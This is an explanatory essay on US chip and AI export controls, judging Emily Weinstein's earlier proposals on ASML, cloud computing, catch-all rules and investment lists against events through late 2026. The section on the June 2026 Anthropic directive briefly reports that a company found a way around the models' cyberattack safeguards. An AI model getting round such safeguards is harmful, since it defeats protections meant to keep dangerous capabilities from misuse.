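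YMTC made a net profit of 33.4 billion yuan, about $5 billion, on revenue of 47 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026). That was more than it had earned in all previous years combined. Unusually high memory prices probably explain much of the 71 percent profit margin, so the shipment figures are better evidence of the company's recovery. YMTC now aims to become the largest NAND supplier by the end of 2027 (Wang, *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027*, 2026). Weinstein had described a risk and did not predict that the company would close, but she underestimated how well it could adapt.

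Her broader forecast of delay and extra cost has proved more accurate. Estevez, the former head of BIS, told The Wire China in 2026 that China still could not make chips comparable to the best American designs, partly because it lacked the equipment. Chinese companies had to connect larger numbers of weaker chips, which used more power and cost more. He has an interest in defending rules he oversaw, but he also conceded that their effect would fade and that he had never expected a huge gap in AI.

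The controls seem to have delayed Chinese chips more than Chinese AI models. The same interview describes China's AI companies as close to their American rivals by some measures, not years behind. Huawei said in April 2026 that DeepSeek had adapted its latest model to run on Huawei chips, but some reports suggested that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips for training. If so, Chinese developers still needed American hardware for the most demanding work, and some could get it. Estevez thought the volume of smuggling was too small to defeat the controls.

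### Whether acting alone brought allies along

Japan and the Netherlands reached a deal with Washington on chipmaking equipment in early 2023, within months of the US rules. This supports the argument that the United States had to move first. Estevez said that allies knew during negotiations that Washington could use the FDPR. Some preferred that it do so, because they could then blame the United States for the lost sales. Weinstein had said that no country wanted another to govern its exports, but that seems to have been wrong for at least some governments.

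The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had another reason to act quickly. In its response to public comments on the 2022 rules, BIS argued that delaying their effective date by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. Long talks with allies could have had the same effect if news of them had leaked.

Kilcrease (2025) gives more credit to diplomacy in *Choking on Export Controls?*. She attributes the deal to persistent negotiation, technical consultations, a clear security justification and the goodwill Biden had built through cooperation on Russia. Pressure and persuasion probably both helped, and the speed of the deal suggests that acting first did less damage than Weinstein feared.

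Later events lend more support to her doubts about relying on unilateral controls. Kilcrease notes that Japan and the Netherlands never matched every US control, such as the ban on citizens working in advanced Chinese factories. Dutch and Japanese companies can also service restricted machines in China, which American companies may not do. Estevez considered this difference small because the allies had restricted major repairs, and he thought the rules were close to parity overall. In December 2024, BIS expanded the FDPR for chips and chipmaking equipment, against Weinstein's advice. Congress has since considered the Match Act, which would apply the FDPR to such equipment more broadly. Estevez opposes the bill because he says a blanket rule would weaken Washington's ability to negotiate, an objection close to Weinstein's.

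South Korea was the ally that worried her most. In 2022 the United States gave Samsung and SK Hynix one-year exemptions for their factories in China, which Weinstein read as recognition of the firms' difficult position rather than as a conciliatory gesture. BIS later extended the relief by allowing the factories to receive certain controlled goods without individual licences, but in September 2025 it withdrew this permission with effect from the end of the year. South Korean companies had gained time to adjust but no lasting assurance, and Weinstein thought this kind of uncertainty would make cooperation harder.

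### Sales of older equipment

Weinstein's compromise on ASML depends on clearly separating equipment for advanced chips from equipment for ordinary ones, but in practice the two overlap. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, can produce finer patterns if a factory exposes the same layer several times. Many other tools work for both old and new chips. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS added controls in 2024 on such tools and on DUV techniques of this kind. It also notes that advanced packaging can combine several older chips to improve performance.

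Equipment can also move between companies. In September 2025, BIS added Chinese firms to the Entity List that it accused of supplying controlled equipment to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. ChangXin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make the fast memory that AI chips need, was not on the list at the time and could still buy American equipment. It had reportedly recalculated its chips' features to stay below the October 2022 thresholds.

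These cases show how older equipment can help China build advanced capacity, but not how much it has helped. Weinstein's earlier point about lost research money also applies to allied suppliers. But she went too far in saying that ASML would go out of business if it could ship nothing to China, and she gave no sales figures to support the claim. A stricter policy could have allowed basic machines while restricting DUV models capable of more advanced work, including parts and repairs for them.

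### Substitution and the H200

Critics also argue that the controls pushed Chinese companies to develop their own technology. CSET expected the 2023 rule to increase this pressure. Estevez rejects the argument because China was already pursuing self-sufficiency, as Weinstein had noted in August 2022. But a government can want domestic chips for years while its companies keep buying better foreign ones. The controls gave those companies a commercial reason to support self-sufficiency, so the controls probably sped up the switch to domestic chips even though they did not start it.

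The Trump administration has partly accepted the case for selling more. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The new processing limit is more than four times the 4,800 threshold that the A100 crossed in 2022.

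To qualify, a chip must already be on sale in the United States, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and Chinese buyers must screen their own customers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the change covers only direct exports from the United States, so BIS still presumes denial for re-exports of the same chips to China from third countries.

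Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement that H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Weinstein's 2022 argument for keeping Nvidia profitable also supports the sales, but her national security condition is much harder to meet with a chip this powerful. Estevez said he would not have allowed the sales.

Beijing may not want the chips. After Washington approved the H20 in 2025, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip designed for China. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, January 2026) noted a claim by David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the H200 too. If that continues, relaxing the controls will do little to slow China's replacement of foreign chips with its own.

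## Her 2023 proposals on cloud computing, AI models and investment

A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip may still be able to rent time on one from a cloud company. A customer in Shanghai, for example, can train an AI model on chips in a Singapore data centre without anyone shipping hardware to China. The October 2022 controls did not prevent this because they applied when someone exported a chip, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was a service outside the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

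Researchers at CSET and CNAS examined this gap in a two-part series that began in May 2023 with CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*. Weinstein's CSET page lists both posts among her work, but the researchers reached their conclusions jointly.

### Two options for cloud computing

BIS treated the cloud customer, not the provider, as the exporter. List-based, end-user and end-use controls cover only goods, software and technology. The researchers therefore concluded in the CSET version of the first post that US-persons controls were "the only legal hook" under the EAR.

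The broader option was to bar Americans and American companies from giving anyone in China access to chips above the October 2022 thresholds. BIS "arguably" had the statutory authority for such a rule but had not written one, and the rule would have left gaps. A data centre run by Alibaba in Virginia could legally buy the chips because they would not be exported to China. It would count as a US person because it was located in the United States, but BIS could probably restrict its cloud sales only if the sales team worked in the United States or American employees knew who was using the chips, which the researchers thought unlikely. Separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies are not US persons, although their American employees are.

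The researchers advised against this option because it seemed unworkable and could do harm. No other country had controls comparable to the US-persons controls, so allies would have had to overhaul their laws to join in. Foreign providers, unlike American ones, could escape the rule by keeping Americans off their China sales teams. Providers also had no duty to record where their customers were or which chips those customers used. BIS could have penalised a provider only after discovering that it had knowingly served a customer in China. Chinese companies could also have rented larger numbers of weaker, uncontrolled chips.

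The second CSET post's narrower option was to stop American cloud providers from supporting China's military, security or intelligence services. This could cover every cloud service, including those running on ordinary chips, because the researchers assumed that any help to the PLA or to companies involved in surveilling Uighurs was against US interests.

This option had a firmer legal basis. Since January 2021, the EAR had barred Americans from supporting foreign military intelligence bodies without a licence, so an American at Baidu's cloud business in Beijing would already have needed one to knowingly serve the PLA's Intelligence Bureau. In December 2022, Congress extended BIS's authority to cover support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence services", but BIS had not used it by June 2023. Even if it had, a French provider could have served the PLA from Indonesia as long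 as no Americans took part in the sale.

The researchers thought targeted controls might be more feasible, but saw many of the same problems. Allies might disagree about which companies were complicit, and providers still would not have to check their customers. Because of military-civil fusion, the researchers wrote, it was "nearly impossible" to be confident that any Chinese entity was purely commercial.

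CSET again opposed controls on American cloud providers in a later comment to BIS. Weinstein's page does not list this comment, so it is safer to attribute it to the centre than to her. CSET argued that BIS had already dealt with the most worrying route, Chinese providers' data centres abroad, by applying its October 2023 chip controls to companies headquartered in China. It also thought that few Chinese companies needed American cloud services while the gap in computing performance was small, and that a ban would make China's AI work harder to observe. The argument about demand was always likely to weaken, since the first post had expected more Chinese firms to rent chips abroad if the gap grew.

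### Catch-all rules for AI models

In *Don't forget the catch-all basics* (CSET, 2023), Weinstein and Wolf turned from chips to AI models. While politicians and AI executives were calling for new regulation, Weinstein and Wolf pointed out that existing export rules already covered some of the dangers. Catch-all controls are end-use rules that apply even to items not on a control list. Since the early 1990s they have covered exports that the exporter knows will support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles.

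"Knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly probable. An exporter cannot claim ignorance if it deliberately avoids learning how a buyer will use the item, and it must resolve anything suspicious it notices before going ahead.

Weinstein and Wolf gave the example of a foreign company sending an American AI model to someone who might use it to develop a missile. Suppose a German company has a copy of an unlisted American model and wants to send it to an aerospace laboratory in another country. The result depends on what the company knows and on how it obtained the model:

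- If the laboratory has said that it will use the model to design missiles, the company needs a US licence.
- If the laboratory refuses to explain its plans, the company must investigate before sending anything.
- If the company suspects nothing but BIS does, BIS can inform it that it needs a licence, which BIS would probably refuse.
- If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, the company can probably send it without a licence.

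The last result follows from section 734.7 of the EAR, which excludes widely disseminated software, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. An American engineer would still need authorisation to help the laboratory use the published model on its missile. US-persons controls restrict the engineer's activity rather than the software, so they apply even if the model is open-source or entirely foreign. Weinstein and Wolf thought BIS could use the authority it gained in December 2022 in the same way if officials could not define clear technical thresholds for dangerous AI.

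They acknowledged that the rules would miss many cases. If neither the exporter nor BIS suspects a weapons use, no licence requirement applies, which is a serious weakness for a technology with so many ordinary uses. The rules also do not apply to foreigners working abroad with foreign models.

In the German example, somebody transfers a copy of the model. But most people use AI models remotely, sending questions to the developer's servers and receiving answers. If that counts as a service, as BIS had long said cloud computing does, ordinary catch-all controls do not clearly apply.

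### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department took a different view on 12 June 2026, when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government acted after another company reported a way around the safeguards on the models' cyberattack capabilities. Anthropic considered the weakness minor, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

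Bloomberg published the order four days later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the order. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, under which BIS can inform a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

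The directive therefore rested partly on a catch-all power, much like the one in Weinstein and Wolf's missile example. In both cases, the government notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for an unlisted model. But their example concerned one transfer to one suspicious recipient, while the Commerce Department applied its order to foreigners everywhere. Section 744.22 concerns specific countries, and the department did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

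It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export, because users never receive the model's weights, the numbers that would let them run their own copy. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. This suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that authority. Harvard Law Review considers the counterargument that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. It finds this unconvincing because the EAR does not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

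Weinstein's 2023 work supports the directive only in part. The catch-all article shows how BIS can restrict an unlisted model by notifying its owner. But in the cloud posts she accepted BIS's position that remote computing was a service, and on that view BIS could not use this power to restrict ordinary use of Fable. US-persons controls would not have justified cutting off every foreigner, but they would have been a more secure basis for a narrower order, since Anthropic is an American company and BIS could already forbid it to knowingly support Chinese military intelligence.

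The directive also shows how few checks there are on this kind of power. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after the models had been offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). An Anthropic customer had sued a week earlier. The withdrawal did not settle whether remote access is an export.

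### Listing Chinese companies to limit AI investment

In August 2023, the Biden administration issued an order to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. For AI, the Treasury planned to focus on companies developing systems used "exclusively" or "primarily" for military, intelligence or mass surveillance purposes. CSET's *Scoping AI for National Security* argued that this test would be nearly impossible to apply. For example, the language-learning app Duolingo and the defence contractor Palantir both used OpenAI's GPT-4, and a driverless-truck company had won a $50 million contract to develop reconnaissance vehicles for the US Army. A follow-up post listed on Weinstein's page describes this argument as its authors' own.

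The post proposed prohibiting investment in named companies instead. The ban would build on the Treasury's list under Executive Order 14032, which Weinstein had criticised in 2021 for its gaps. The Treasury would update the list regularly and extend the ban from publicly traded securities to acquisitions, loans and joint ventures involving private companies. It could begin by checking the Entity List and the Pentagon's section 1260H list for companies missing from its own, such as iFlytek and the chip designer Cambricon. The ban would also cover companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones.

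Investors would then know which companies to avoid, and the government would not have to define military AI. A definition based on technical features could cover ordinary car makers or soon become obsolete. The authors conceded that companies could change their names or hide their affiliations, leaving the government to play "whack-a-mole". Investors would also have to notify the Treasury of a wider range of deals, which might reveal some companies that the list missed.

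The narrower cloud option, the catch-all rules and the investment list all focus on who will use a technology, or for what, because AI has too many harmless uses to control by technical features alone. This approach works better when the user is easy to identify. An investor normally examines a company's owners and business before buying a stake, so a list of names is a useful starting point. A cloud customer may need little more than an account and a way to pay, and a military institute could rent chips through a front company that appears on no list. In the Cadence case, an alias of a well-known military university obtained products from a company that had export control duties, and a cloud provider with no duty to check would presumably be easier to deceive.

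Weinstein and her co-authors accepted such gaps because they thought broader bans would do too much harm. That was reasonable in 2023, when CSET believed that few Chinese companies needed American cloud services. It is harder to defend if many Chinese companies now depend on foreign data centres for their most advanced work.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose a broader approach in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

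The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is the score from the earlier chip rules. About 2,400 A100s would reach the threshold. BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to operate as one.

An operator that starts providing this much power to such companies after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Operators that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one. BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts.

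| | Broader option (2023) | Narrower option (2023) | BIS rule (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Anyone in China | Chinese military, security and intelligence users | Companies headquartered or owned in China, Macau or other embargoed countries |
| Computing power | Chips above the October 2022 thresholds | Any | Advanced AI chips above a combined limit |
| Who needs the licence | Americans and US companies | Americans and US companies | Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips |

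BIS found a legal route that the 2023 posts had overlooked. Even if the EAR do not cover a cloud service, they cover the chips it runs on, so BIS can restrict the sale of those chips according to how the data centre will use them. The French provider in Indonesia would now need a licence to supply a Chinese company with large amounts of computing power from controlled chips, even if it employed no Americans. However, the rule targets foreign data centres and appears not to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

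It is also easier to establish where a company is headquartered than whether it has military ties. A Beijing company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The broader 2023 option covered only users in China, so it would have missed that subsidiary but included a German car maker's Shanghai office, which the new rule does not cover. BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. The 2023 posts had warned that controls would probably fail without such checks.

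Customers can still use front companies to hide their real owners. They might also stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected data centres, although training one large model across them would be difficult. BIS plainly expects some evasion. It added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, and threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

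The rule reduces the disadvantage to American providers that worried the researchers in 2023, because foreign providers using the same chips face the same requirement. But it extends US control over foreign businesses, which Weinstein had wanted to keep to a minimum. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. It is too early to know how much Chinese access the rule will prevent.

In the same rule, BIS formally removed a control list entry for AI model weights that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 but nobody had enforced. So catch-all powers are probably still the main way to restrict an AI model under the EAR.

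### Her move to the Commerce Department

Weinstein became a senior adviser in the office of the under secretary who heads BIS, under an arrangement that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and other organisations. CSET also gave her the title of Commerce Department Fellow. It gives no dates for either role, but her work on the August 2023 investment order suggests that she moved to Commerce after that month. CSET now lists her as an alumna but still describes the Commerce job as current, so it is unclear whether she remains there.

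There is no public evidence that she helped write any particular BIS rule. She also appears not to have written or spoken publicly about export controls since joining the department, so her views on the June 2026 directive and the November rule are unknown.
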